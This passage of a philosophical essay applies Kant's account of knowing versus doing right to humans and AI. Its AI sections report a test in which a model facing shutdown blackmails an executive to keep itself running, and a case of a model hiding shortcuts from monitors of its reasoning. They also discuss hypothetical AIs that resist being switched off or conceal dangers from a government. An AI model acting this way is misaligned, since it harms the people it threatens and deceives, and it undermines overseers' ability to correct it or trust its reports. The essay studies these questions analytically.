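The mirror also worked only if the experimenters had mentioned fairness beforehand. Otherwise, participants changed their standards to fit their conduct, and some said that giving themselves the better task was the moral choice. Kant similarly says that people reinterpret the law to suit what they want.

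A later article by Batson, Thompson and Chen, *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, tested two simpler explanations: that people cheated because they weren't thinking about fairness, and that honest winners accounted for the high self-ratings. It found no support for either. The experimenters secretly watched the coin flips and identified the cheats, who still rated themselves at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for those who never flipped.

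It is less certain whether the cheats fool themselves. *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* reports four studies with 320 people, using a game in which one player decides how to split money with another. People agreed to use a coin flip only if they could fudge the result, which suggests that they knew what they were doing. This supports Formosa's view that evil does not require self-deception.

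Sie doubts that the participants broke any duty they really accepted. Suppose someone kneels to pick up a stranger's spilled groceries and spots an expensive-looking bracelet just before a second helper arrives. It would be generous to toss a coin for it, but few people would think they had to. Getting to assign the tasks may seem like similar luck. Sie thinks people readily endorse a principle when someone presents it as moral, even if they don't live by it. This is a good defence of the participants who took the better task without tossing a coin, but it is less convincing for those who chose to toss a coin, lost, and took the better task anyway.

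Batson's ten coin-flippers were far too few to show how common such cheating is. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran a larger online version in which people chose between 5 and 20 minutes of arithmetic. In one study, 242 people said they would flip their own coin, and 168 (69 per cent) then reported getting the short task. With fair coins, about 121 should have got the long task, but only 74 took it. So roughly four in ten of those who lost the flip cheated, and the rest did the extra work even though nobody could have caught them.

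The honesty of those six in ten makes it harder to prove from experience that all human beings are evil, though Kant could reply that being honest required only fifteen minutes of arithmetic.

In a related 2007 study, Valdesolo and DeSteno reported that people judge a selfish act more leniently when a member of their own group commits it. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”* repeated the experiment with 610 Americans and a variant with 606, and did not reproduce the original findings. The experiment tested how people judge others, so this failure doesn't directly undermine the coin results.

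### Professors of ethics

*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects. The ethicists held stricter views on some issues but did not behave significantly better on any, which suggests that moral insight is not enough to make people behave better.

The contrast was sharpest over eating meat. A draft of *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) gives these figures for what the professors thought of regularly eating mammals such as cows and pigs, and whether they had eaten any at their last evening meal.

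| Group | Called it morally bad | Ate it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists who called eating meat bad were less likely to have eaten it at their last dinner (27 per cent, compared with 52 per cent of the rest). Some of that 27 per cent may not have broken their own rule, because eating meat at one dinner doesn't make someone a regular meat-eater.

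Schwitzgebel and Rust checked another duty without relying on self-reports, by sending the professors emails that seemed to come from students. Professors who had said it was bad not to consistently answer student emails replied to 63 per cent of the test emails, and those who hadn't said so replied to 61 per cent. Among 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and received all three test emails, only 31 per cent answered all three. Some said later that they had been thinking only of students whose names they recognized.

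In a survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better than their colleagues on nearly every issue. But they held stricter views about eating meat and also reported eating less of it. Reflection may have led them to eat less, or people who already avoided meat may have been drawn to ethics.

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, take their findings as a prima facie challenge to the view that explicit reasoning has much power over moral behaviour. The findings are a stronger challenge to Socrates than to Kant. Rust and Schwitzgebel count Kant among the optimists about this power because he thought philosophy could strengthen people against their inclinations. But he also thought that ordinary people already know their duty, so he had little reason to expect ethics professors to behave better than chemists.

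An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Reflection might make some ethicists more scrupulous and give others better excuses, as Bruno's cleverness does for him. Schwitzgebel and Rust raise this possibility and also suggest that ethicists might have behaved worse than their colleagues if they had never studied ethics.

### Psychopaths

The professors presumably care about morality to some extent. Psychopaths are a harder case, because their personality disorder involves a lack of feeling for others as well as frequent wrongdoing. In 2010 Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopaths, healthy people and offenders who weren't psychopaths. All three groups judged harming someone through physical contact less permissible than harming them in other ways, even when both kinds of harm did more good overall. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand the difference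 between right and wrong but don't care about it.

*Rational, emotional, or both?* cites this study among others for the view that psychopathic people know what is right but have too little motivation to do it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* also supports this view. In that study, 102 students were asked whether a harmful act was acceptable for a greater good and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. However, the students were only imagining what they would do, and few if any would have been clinical psychopaths.

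Later evidence suggests that the view that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care is too simple. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld pooled results from 4,376 people in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* and found a small but statistically significant link between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of American online workers which suggests that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their grasp of what society considers wrong and in their own standards.

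Even a correct answer may not reflect moral understanding. Psychologists sometimes ask people to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to the office. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses an experiment in which participants knew that exactly half the items belonged in each group. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers. The article suggests that intelligent people can do well by picking up patterns in how others use moral language. Someone could sort the wrongs correctly by predicting what other people would say, as Clara might in her ethics exam.

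The experiments therefore can't show which of Kant's categories a psychopath belongs to, because psychopaths in different categories could give the same answers to the dilemmas. A psychopath who feels some respect for the law but overrides it is like Bruno, while one who feels none would be "morally dead" in Kant's phrase, and so not evil, however much harm he did.

### AI models that express moral doubts and go ahead

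In *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, some large language models also described a harmful act as unethical and then carried it out. The study placed models from several companies in fictional workplace dilemmas.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from the same kind of test. A model whose goal is to serve American interests learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the man responsible is having an affair. It writes that using the affair against him is "an ethical gray area" and could count as blackmail. It then writes that being shut down would stop it from pursuing its goal, and decides to threaten him.

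The model's text looks much like Kant's ranking, because it mentions a moral consideration and then puts something else above it. Even "gray area" sounds like one of Bruno's excuses. But the model puts a goal from its instructions first, and it isn't obvious that such a goal is anything like self-love.

The test was also meant to make an impression. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying its point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Such tests can show that a model is capable of blackmail under pressure, but not how often the model would resort to it in ordinary use.

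Kutasov and colleagues think that when a model's safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from its pretraining text, which includes a lot of science fiction. On their account, it treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as a fictional AI would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, whereas a person wouldn't become more dishonest because someone called him by a different name.

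### Training a model on reasons

The same researchers then tried to change the model's conduct. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime 22 per cent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI refused similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

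Training on advice matched the best result from the refusals, a rate of about 1 per cent, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text. In the advice conversations, a human user faces the dilemma, perhaps a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the AI only says what it thinks the user should do. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

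These results are the best evidence in this section for the hope that moral understanding changes conduct. Examples of good behaviour had little effect, but explanations of why it was good had a large one, even in situations quite unlike the training. However, an estate agent who took a course on advising honest sellers might well be no more honest afterwards.

But the experiment doesn't show that the model discovered a moral truth and was moved by it, because the researchers chose which reasons to teach and the training changed the model directly. Other kinds of text also changed its conduct. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent. Instructing the model to stop at nothing in pursuit of its goals made misconduct more frequent. If text can make a model's conduct either better or worse, the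 model may be responding to the text whether or not the text is right.

Good test results can also be misleading. After training on scenarios like those in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Kant would call the near-zero rate mere legality. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests can't rule out situations in which even Opus 4.5 would cause harm.

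### Whether "this is wrong" is only learned text

All of this assumes that a model that writes "this is wrong" has recognized that the act is wrong, which may not be true. Models learn to write from human text, in which people who contemplate blackmail often remark that it is wrong, and quite a few then do it anyway. A model might produce both the remark and the threat because such stories tend to go that way, without recognizing that blackmail is wrong. Its behavior would then not show a gap between knowing and doing.

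The effect of changing the AI's name supports this reading, as does another finding in *Teaching Claude Why*. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked "what do you think?", and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn to describe a set of values without giving the same answers about itself.

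The model's moral sentences have some connection with its actions, so the crudest version of the reading, on which they have none, fails. Training on ethical explanations changed its actions as well as its words. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to do better on the blackmail test, and Kutasov and colleagues infer that they had "somewhat" internalized it. But the same training could have improved both their memory and their conduct without either affecting the other. And even if the sentences do affect the model's actions, the model might not recognize that morality has any authority over it.

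Researchers also can't settle the matter by reading what a model writes while it works. In October 2026 Google reported, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, that during one training run it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who went by the reasoning alone would have overestimated how much the model had improved. A person who behaved like this would seem to be hiding something, but a simpler explanation for the model's behaviour is that training penalized certain sentences, so it wrote fewer of them.

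Even without experiments, we have reason to take a person's "this is wrong" at face value, because each of us knows from our own case what it is like to see that we ought to do something and not want to. Kant relies on this when he asks what the man before the gallows would say. We can't rely on our own experience in this way with a language model, whose sentences could be the same whether or not it recognized anything. If the blackmailing model recognized nothing, it is closer to Clara than to Bruno. It could still ruin the man it threatened, but it wouldn't be an example of what Kant meant by evil.

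## Would a superintelligence that grasps morality be moved by it?

A language model may write "this is wrong" without recognizing that anything is wrong. A superintelligence might really understand morality, and some people hope it would then act on that understanding. Their argument has five premises.

1. Moral requirements bind all rational beings, and reason can discover them.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
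3. It would recognize that they bind it too.
4. This recognition would give it a motive to comply.
5. The motive would outrank its other goals.

Suppose a superintelligence runs a country's electricity supply and aims to make power as cheap as possible. It has designed a dam that would save 40 million euros a year, but its calculations show that the dam might burst and flood a village. The government will approve the dam only if it doesn't learn of this danger. If the five premises are true, the AI will work out that hiding the danger is wrong, see that this applies to its own conduct, have some motive to report the danger, and report it even though power will then cost more.

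The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. Someone who thinks each is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all five are true at about 33 per cent. If a premise is false, the AI might still report the danger, but for a reason other than its grasp of morality, perhaps because its makers trained it to be open with governments.

### Why intelligence might not bring good goals

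In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument against the hope. He claims that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. An AI could be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes on a graph.

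Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes it from the much stronger claim that a highly intelligent system is about equally likely to have any goal. If an immoral superintelligence is possible, superintelligence doesn't guarantee morality, but an immoral superintelligence could still be unlikely.

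An intelligent agent also has a reason to keep its current final goal. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) defends the orthogonality thesis partly on this ground. In a summary of the article, Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, so his present goal gives him a reason not to change it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, applies the same reasoning to an AI that makes paperclips. He supposes that something prompts this AI to ask whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, so it will nearly always keep its own. He describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds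 unless the first AI changes its goal, and promises to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it does. The first AI then gives up its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

### The case for the hope

Many people find it natural to think that cleverer people are better at moral reasoning. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg the most striking exception. This is weak evidence that intelligence improves moral reasoning, because the Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists from their posts in 1933, and people don't need unusual intelligence to oppose a government that persecutes them.

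Dung also discusses a more careful argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cites research on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a system that became generally intelligent might become morally responsive in the process, and removing this responsiveness without damaging its other abilities might be hard. Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence would be moral.

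Dung replies that a superintelligence could give the best answers to moral questions and write the best papers on ethics without caring what it ought to do. He adds that developers can train AI systems to pursue almost any score. Some systems trained on video games have collected points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game. These cases show that a system can have a narrow skill and a pointless goal. But Railton's suggestion concerns general abilities, and Dung leaves open whether developers could combine very general abilities with just any goal.

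Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who expect superintelligence to threaten human survival use "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Beings with general intelligence can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that enjoying the game matters more than winning.

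Müller and Cannon imagine an AI that plays the board game Go. People who fear such an AI suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström answers that the AI could certainly consider this thought, but that intelligence also helps us to reject false ones. A more intelligent being is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" just means "useful for winning at Go", then it is false that anything is more important than winning. He sees that this answer assumes there is no objective standard of importance, and so he considers what would follow if there were one. He thinks the hope would come true if three claims were true together:

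1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it is true, a superintelligent paperclip maker will probably abandon paperclips. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, had already listed moral realism among four challenges to the usual theory of AI goals, and found all four far from conclusive. In 2021 he was still sceptical, but he conceded that his defence was partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why an AI couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström had replied that such an AI would never have had paperclips as its final goal. But this reply assumes that AIs can have fixed final goals,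 which is false if the Tall Order is true.

He also reports an intermediate possibility that the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out to him. An AI that reflects on its final goal might end up with one of just a few goals, depending on the goal it started with. This falls between the orthogonality thesis, under which the AI could end up with almost any goal, and the Tall Order, under which it would always end up with the same one.

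The third claim of the Tall Order combines having a moral motive with acting on it. Kant's account of human beings separates the two. Häggström dismisses the idea of an AI that revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones, because an AI's goals are by definition whatever it acts to achieve. He is right about the word "goal", but an AI could still judge another goal better than its own and not adopt it. Bruno does much the same when he judges that he ought to give travellers full measure but keeps to his old maxim.

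Müller and Cannon cite Kant as holding that higher levels of rationality or intelligence bring better moral insight and better moral motivation. Kant thought a perfectly rational will would be perfectly moral, but he didn't think this about intelligence. He opens the *Groundwork* by warning that understanding, wit and judgement can do great harm in someone without a good will, and that a scoundrel's coolness makes him far more dangerous (4:393–394).

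### If there is a moral truth to find

Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* defends the orthogonality thesis without discussing this question, because no experiment can currently settle it. We can grant the hope's first two premises, that Kant's moral law binds every rational being and that a superintelligence would work out what it requires. The second seems plausible, since Kant thinks ordinary people can already do this.

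Even so, people might not like what it found. Häggström recalls that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers what would follow if morality required us to produce as much pleasure as possible. An AI that acted on this would turn all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are not very efficient at that. Bostrom suggested leaving people the Milky Way and using the other galaxies for pleasure. An essay on Oxford University Press's page *What might superintelligences value?* similarly warns that an AI designed to be friendly might discover a higher purpose and conclude that humans don't matter. Kant's moral law offers people more protection, because it forbids using any person merely as a means (4:429).

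### Knowing the rules and being bound by them

An AI could know what morality requires without seeing that the requirement applies to it. Someone who isn't Jewish can learn which foods are kosher and go on eating prawns. Clara, the merely prudent debtor, sees all of morality the way that person sees kosher rules, and Kant thought that even the most rational mortal being might be like her. The grid AI could predict that people would call it wrong to hide the danger, and treat that judgment as information about how they would react if they found out.

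The Kant scholar Dieter Schönecker argues in *Kant's Argument from Moral Feelings* (2022) that computers can't get any further than this. On his reading of Kant:

1. People work out by reason what the moral law requires, but they know that it binds them only through the feeling of respect.
2. A feeling exists only if there is someone for whom it is like something to have it.
3. There is nothing it is like to be a computer.
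4. Computers therefore have no feeling of respect, and can't understand the categorical imperative as a command.

Schönecker compares the computer to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. In Schönecker's view, a computer that applied the test of universal law to every possible act would be like Mary before she leaves the room. It could act in accordance with duty, but it would have no idea what it was doing.

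Schönecker bases his reading partly on Kant's remark in the *Groundwork* that "What I immediately recognize as a law for me, I cognize with respect" (4:401). Bojanowski had replied to an earlier version of this view in *Why Kant Is Not a Moral Intuitionist* (2017). He agrees that respect makes people feel the law's obligatory character, but argues that they know through reason that the law is valid. On his account, respect is what this knowledge feels like to a being whose desires the law restricts. This account fits better with Kant's usual view that the feeling follows the judgement, and with his denial that moral feeling supplies knowledge.

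If Bojanowski is right, a superintelligence without feelings might know that it ought to report the danger. But if affectivists are right that respect moves people through feeling, it might still have no motive to do so. The hope would then fail for lack of a motive, whereas Schönecker thinks it fails earlier, for lack of moral knowledge.

Schönecker raises two problems for his own argument. The first is that a holy will, like a computer, has no moral feelings, yet it wills what the law requires. He answers that a holy being has a will and a computer doesn't, but admits that it isn't easy to say how such a being acts for the sake of the law. The second is that computers might be able to feel. Minds seem to have evolved from matter, so he grants that one could arise in a machine, but he thinks this very unlikely, because a computer is primitive compared with a single living cell. He sees no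 more reason to think that a computer has a mind than that a sewing machine has one. This comparison is less convincing for a superintelligence, which would presumably be less like a sewing machine than an ordinary computer is.

### Whether a machine could give itself a law

Other writers think that machines lack autonomy, which for Kant means acting on a law of one's own reason. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that AI systems follow laws supplied by programmers and training data and can't depart from what causes them to act. Sanwoolu cites several scholars, including Manna and Nath, who take Kant's moral agents to be rational human beings.

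The philosopher Yuk Hui agrees about autonomy. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, he holds that machines cannot have it by definition, because a machine always follows rules that someone else imposes on it. In his book *Kant Machine*, he proposes a "Kantian Moral Test", which Roome's *Book Review* (2026) describes as a test of whether a machine can really give itself moral laws. This differs from the moral version that some people have suggested of Alan Turing's test, which checks whether a machine can converse like a person. Hui thinks that current systems fail his own test, however fluent they are.

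Kant says that if everything about human beings belonged to the chain of causes in time, they would be automata, like the mechanical flute player and duck that the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built in the 1730s (5:101). Self-consciousness would make human beings thinking automata, but they would be wrong to believe they were free.

But Kant also thinks that human conduct, as we observe it, is as strictly caused as a machine's. If we knew enough about a person's way of thinking and circumstances, we could predict his actions as exactly as a solar eclipse, and he would still be free (5:99). So Sanwoolu's point about causes can't by itself show that an AI isn't free, because it applies to humans too. Hui's point about imposed rules has a similar difficulty, because children learn most of their moral rules from adults, and Kant thinks they can later recognize these rules as demands of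 their own reason. Someone would have to show that an AI couldn't do the same.

Kant believes that people are free because they are aware of the moral law, like the man in his gallows example. Nobody can look inside an AI for this awareness, and an AI without it might still say the right things, so it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a machine had passed Hui's test.

Sanwoolu thinks developers don't need to answer this question. They could build an AI that forms maxims for its actions and checks whether everyone could act on them, even if the AI isn't a moral agent. A sniffer dog can do its job well or badly, and missing something may cause serious harm, but nobody blames the dog. This proposal might well protect the village. But under it, people would try to make a superintelligence behave well instead of hoping that morality would move it.

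### Whether recognition would bring a motive

Suppose the grid AI does recognize that it ought to report the danger. Motivational internalists hold that it then has some motive to report it, because nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something and be completely unmoved. Bostrom considers the stronger claim that anyone who fully understands the moral facts must act on them. He says that even this needn't undermine the orthogonality thesis, because an AI might be excellent at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to understand the moral facts fully.

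For comparison, Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day, though he knows agony hurts just as much on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and says only that the man could still be very good at planning.

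Those who defend the hope that a superintelligence would be moved by the morality it grasps can point out that realism and internalism are both respectable views. Dung gives these figures for specialists in the nature of morality who took part in a 2020 survey of philosophers.

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% |
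| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% |

The hope that a superintelligence that grasps morality will be moved by it needs both moral realism and internalism to be true. The figures Dung quotes imply that somewhere between about 7 and 41 per cent of specialists hold both views. If the two views were statistically independent, the share would be about 27 per cent. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower than that.

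Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't help even if it were true. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Consider a professor who lectures on ethics but has no inclination to do anything she calls right. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they say that she doesn't really judge acts to be right, and is perhaps using the word as other people use it. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists will likewise conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. As Dung remarks, this isn't comforting. Defining sincere moral judgement in this way doesn't give a superintelligence any motive to act morally.

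This is a good answer to internalists whose claim is about words or concepts, but Kant's claim is about what reason can do. He thinks recognizing the law produces respect in human beings, and his view would be false if people recognized it and felt nothing. That still doesn't settle what would happen in a machine, because Kant's explanation of respect assumes a being that can feel and has inclinations for the law to check. Many internalists add a similar condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational, which a superintelligence might not meet.

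### Whether the motive would come first

Now suppose that the grid AI has a real moral motive. According to Kant, human beings have one too, but rank it below self-love. If he is right, grasping morality doesn't guarantee putting it first. To expect a superintelligence to put morality first, we would need a reason to think it differs from humans in this respect.

The difference between having a moral motive and putting it first is easy to miss in an AI. Suppose the grid AI compares plans by how much money they save, but subtracts 100 million euros from any plan that involves hiding a serious danger. It will report the danger from the dam, because hiding it would save only 40 million. It will also report the danger in every smaller project, and may have an excellent record. Then it designs a larger dam that would save 150 million, and hides the risk. With a bigger penalty, it would still hide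 a danger if the savings were large enough. If the AI put morality first, it would rule out every plan that involved hiding a danger and then choose the cheapest of the rest.

Bostrom argues that an agent could pursue any course of action if it had standing desires strong enough to override its other motives. Kant thinks that strength alone can't explain what a free being does, because such a being also has to adopt a maxim. On either view, an AI could have a real moral motive and still act against it.

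Kant says that radical evil belongs to human beings, not to rational beings as such. Even the most widely applicable arguments for it show only that any finite being would be tempted. We therefore can't infer from Kant whether a superintelligence would rank morality first, as we hope, or second.

Kant's remark that a person with no competing incentive would simply follow the moral law (6:36) gives better support to those who hope a superintelligence that grasps morality would be moved by it. An AI wouldn't get hungry, grow old or envy its neighbours, and it wouldn't have been indulged as a child. If it recognized the law and had nothing like self-love, nothing would stop it from doing what it knew was right.

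This argument is strong if we grant that the moral law would be an incentive for the AI at all. Such an AI could also act without having desires, since Kant thinks morality itself gives people ends, chiefly their own perfection and the happiness of others (6:385). An AI that pursued only these ends might do a great deal of good. But it would be very different from the systems people have reason to worry about, which would have some other goal, such as cheap electricity.

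A superintelligence might also rank its goals better because it was more rational. Kant thinks evil people exempt themselves from a law whose authority they accept, and a clear thinker might find that hard to do. Bruno keeps cheating partly because he is good at not looking closely at what he is doing. If Papish is right that evil requires self-deception, a mind that couldn't deceive itself couldn't be evil.

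However, Bruno deceives himself because he wants to think he is honest. An AI that had no wish to think well of itself could hide the danger without an excuse. Formosa also holds that the worst people may not need to deceive themselves. And as with Korsgaard's argument, "more rational" could mean better at reasoning or more willing to let reason decide one's aims. A superintelligence would be better at reasoning, but the hope depends on its also being more willing to let reason decide its aims.

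### Whether a trained goal is self-love

Kant defines self-love so broadly that it may include even the grid AI's desire for cheap electricity for other people. He claims that any principle that moves people because of an object they want, and not because of its form as a law, comes under "the general principle of self-love or one's own happiness" (5:22). If this applies to the grid AI, it has the kind of incentive that human beings rank above the law.

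Kant's argument goes roughly as follows.

1. An object can determine someone's will only through the pleasure they expect from its becoming real.
2. This pleasure depends on their capacity to feel, since it is a matter of how the object affects them.
3. Happiness is a rational being's awareness that life is agreeable throughout its whole existence.
4. To make happiness the highest ground of one's choices is to act on the principle of self-love.
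5. So every principle that depends on a desired object comes under self-love.

The argument doesn't work for an AI that feels no pleasure. The rewards that developers often use to train systems don't take the place of pleasure, because a reward in this sense is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the system. The system may go on pursuing cheap power after training ends, when it no longer receives any rewards, and it need not find the pursuit agreeable.

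If pleasure is an attitude, as Rueger thinks Kant held, it is a little easier to imagine an AI having something like it, provided an AI could have attitudes at all. But Kant would still need to show that the attitude concerned the AI's own happiness, and an AI might be indifferent to its own condition.

In a note to the preface of the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant defines desire without mentioning pleasure. He says that a being has a faculty of desire if it can use its representations to bring about what they represent (5:9n). An architect who pictures a house and gets it built has this ability, and perhaps so does an AI that plans a dam and gets it built. In the same note, Kant leaves open whether pleasure must come before desire or can sometimes follow it. He probably has morality in mind as the case where pleasure follows, since he thinks that moral feeling follows the law. He didn't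 consider a being that was moved by an object but expected no pleasure from it.

A Kantian could decide that such an AI has no incentives in the strict sense, and that its goal drives it only as a mainspring drives a clock. The AI would then be free of self-love, but it also wouldn't choose maxims, and the moral law couldn't be an incentive for it.

If the AI does choose maxims and the moral law moves it, it has at least two incentives, and they can conflict. Kant's argument at 6:36 would then apply even if the AI's other incentive isn't self-love. The AI would have to either pursue cheap power only as far as morality allows, or obey morality only when doing so doesn't interfere with getting cheap power.

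An AI without self-love might also behave as if it had some. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to preserve itself, because it can usually do more for the goal if it still exists. The grid AI might resist being switched off simply because power would then get more expensive. Kant says inclination is always a sign of need, and an AI with any ambitious goal will need electricity, computers and freedom from interference. It could want these and put them ahead of the village without caring about itself.

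The AI would be harder to call evil, because Kant says that people bring the propensity to evil on themselves by freely adopting a maxim. If training fixed how the AI ranks its goals and it could never have ranked them differently, it wouldn't be to blame, though the dam would be just as dangerous.

Developers could also train an AI to care about people, as researchers tried to do by teaching Claude models ethical reasons. If the AI's kindness came only from training, Kant would probably call that kindness amiable but deny that it had moral worth, as he does with the kindness of good-natured people. The villagers would probably be content with an amiable AI, as long as its kindness outweighed its interest in cheap power.

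### Four kinds of superintelligence

How moral knowledge would affect a superintelligence depends on which of Kant's kinds of being it resembled. A machine couldn't be holy in his full sense, because it would have needs, such as electricity, but it might have no goal that could conflict with morality. It would be closest to human beings if it recognized the moral law as a command and had goals that could conflict with that law. The table shows what each kind of superintelligence would do if it discovered that its dam might burst.

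| Kind of being | What the moral law would be to it | What moral knowledge would do | What it would do about the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holy | A description of what it already wills | Guide everything it does | Report the danger, whatever the cost |
| Finite and divided | A command that competes with its other goals | Give it a real motive, which it could rank first or second | Report the danger if it ranks the law first; otherwise, only if its other goals allow |
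| Merely prudent | A fact about what people approve of | Help it predict how people will react | Report the danger only if hiding it would cost more than it saved |
| Devilish | A command that it accepts as valid and hates | Show it what to do in order to be wicked | Hide the danger because hiding it is wrong |
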